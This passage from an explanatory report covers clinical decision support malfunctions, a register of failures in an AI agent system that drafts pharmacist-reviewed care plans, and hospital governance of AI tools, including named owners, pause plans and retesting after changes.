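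Later malfunctions had other causes. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes nine that involved a drug's route, meaning how it is given. Some rules fired when they should not have, and others failed to fire. A drug-interaction rule with the wrong list of routes might veto an antibiotic cream even though very little of the drug reaches the blood.

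A rule can become unsuitable without any change to its code. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025) examined about 1,500 alerts at Mayo Clinic. In April 2023, clinicians began to override one alert about infection precautions much more often. Technical staff found no error in its logic, but the hospital had ended universal masking at about the same time. The charts showed when the overrides increased, but the researchers had to interview staff to learn why.

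Data can also back up staff when colleagues doubt their reports. In *Data-based program management of system-wide IV smart pump integration*, staff reported that orders no longer filled in the rate on infusion pumps. Colleagues dismissed questions about recent software upgrades until pump data showed more than 900 failures in two weeks, compared with 80 to 90 in the previous two months. The upgrades were the cause.

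### A register of 31 failures

The *Complete escape register catalog*, a supplement with data up to March 29, 2026, lists 31 failures, or "escapes", in a system of AI agents that drafts care plans for a pharmacist to review. The developers record the cause, the fix and the test of the fix for each failure, and they never delete an entry.

In one entry, a developer reorganising the code accidentally removed the check for warfarin with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. In another, a language model calculated a patient's age as 85 in one run and 86 in the next. The developers had written a fixed calculation for age but had never connected it to the agents that needed it. A test of that calculation alone would have passed, so a hospital also has to test whether each rule changes what the doctor sees.

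Better drafts caused a third failure. One agent wrote a draft for each case, and the system raised the case's urgency if a second agent objected to the draft. The second agent agreed with an improved draft for a high-risk patient, so the system marked the case green. The developers added a rule that such patients must be at least yellow. An update that improves order suggestions could weaken another safeguard in the same way.

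The catalogue marks 21 failures as closed, which it defines as having a validated fixed rule to prevent recurrence. However, the developers closed two because they decided the test case was at fault, and some others involved ordinary repairs to the code. Of the remaining ten entries, five are open, three are deferred, one was a rejected proposal and one became a planned feature. The open entries include a safety check that covers only two high-risk drugs, warfarin and digoxin.

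The evidence that the fixes work is weak. The developers ran the system 81 times on four invented patients, and many fixes passed on "4/4" cases. Four independent successes would still be consistent with a failure rate of up to 53%. The register is more useful as a model of record-keeping, because each past failure can become a permanent test case.

### Who owns the rules, and who can switch the software off?

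*AI Safety in Health Systems* (Joyce, Economou and Silcox, 2026) recommends that each AI tool have one owner who understands the clinical work and another who understands the technology. A hospital needs its own technology owner even if a vendor supplies the tool. A separate team should oversee them, preferably with no overlapping members, so that the people who introduced the tool do not judge it alone.

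A senior pharmacist could own the drug rules for suggested orders, and the laboratory and radiology departments could own theirs. The technology owner would be responsible for the model, the order catalogue and the connections between systems. Each rule still needs one named person responsible for it, because the pharmacy and the software team can easily each assume that the other is handling a fault in a drug code.

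Joyce and colleagues call for a named person to be accountable for final safety decisions, but let each health system choose that person. They also recommend safety limits set in advance, a plan for pausing the tool, and a backup process to use while it is off. A sensible arrangement would let the pharmacist or software manager on call switch off the suggestions without waiting for a committee. Switching them back on should require the oversight team's approval.

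The hospital also has to decide what to switch off. If the allergy filter fails, staff should stop the drug suggestions and leave the signing warnings on, because switching off only the filter would let the model's unfiltered suggestions reach doctors. The software should do the same automatically if it cannot reach the filter. Doctors can then use ordinary search and order sets, which is another reason to maintain them.

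Joyce and colleagues recommend that hospitals ask vendors to disclose version changes that may affect patient safety. The hospital can then decide which tests to repeat.

| Change | What to retest |
|---|---|
| Someone edits a rule | Every rule, in case the edit affected the wrong one |
| The vendor updates the model | Simulated consultations in varied wording, then a short silent run |
| Drug codes or the order catalogue change | Every rule that uses them, with newly entered orders |
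| The health record or a connected service changes or restarts | The full set of simulated patients |
| A guideline or hospital practice changes | The content of the affected rules, then their dangerous and safe cases |
| A measure passes its limit or a serious near miss occurs | The failed case and others like it |

The hospital also has to reassign responsibilities when staff leave. For example, if the pharmacist who owns the kidney rules leaves and nobody is named as a successor, the overnight test may send its warning to an inbox that nobody reads.
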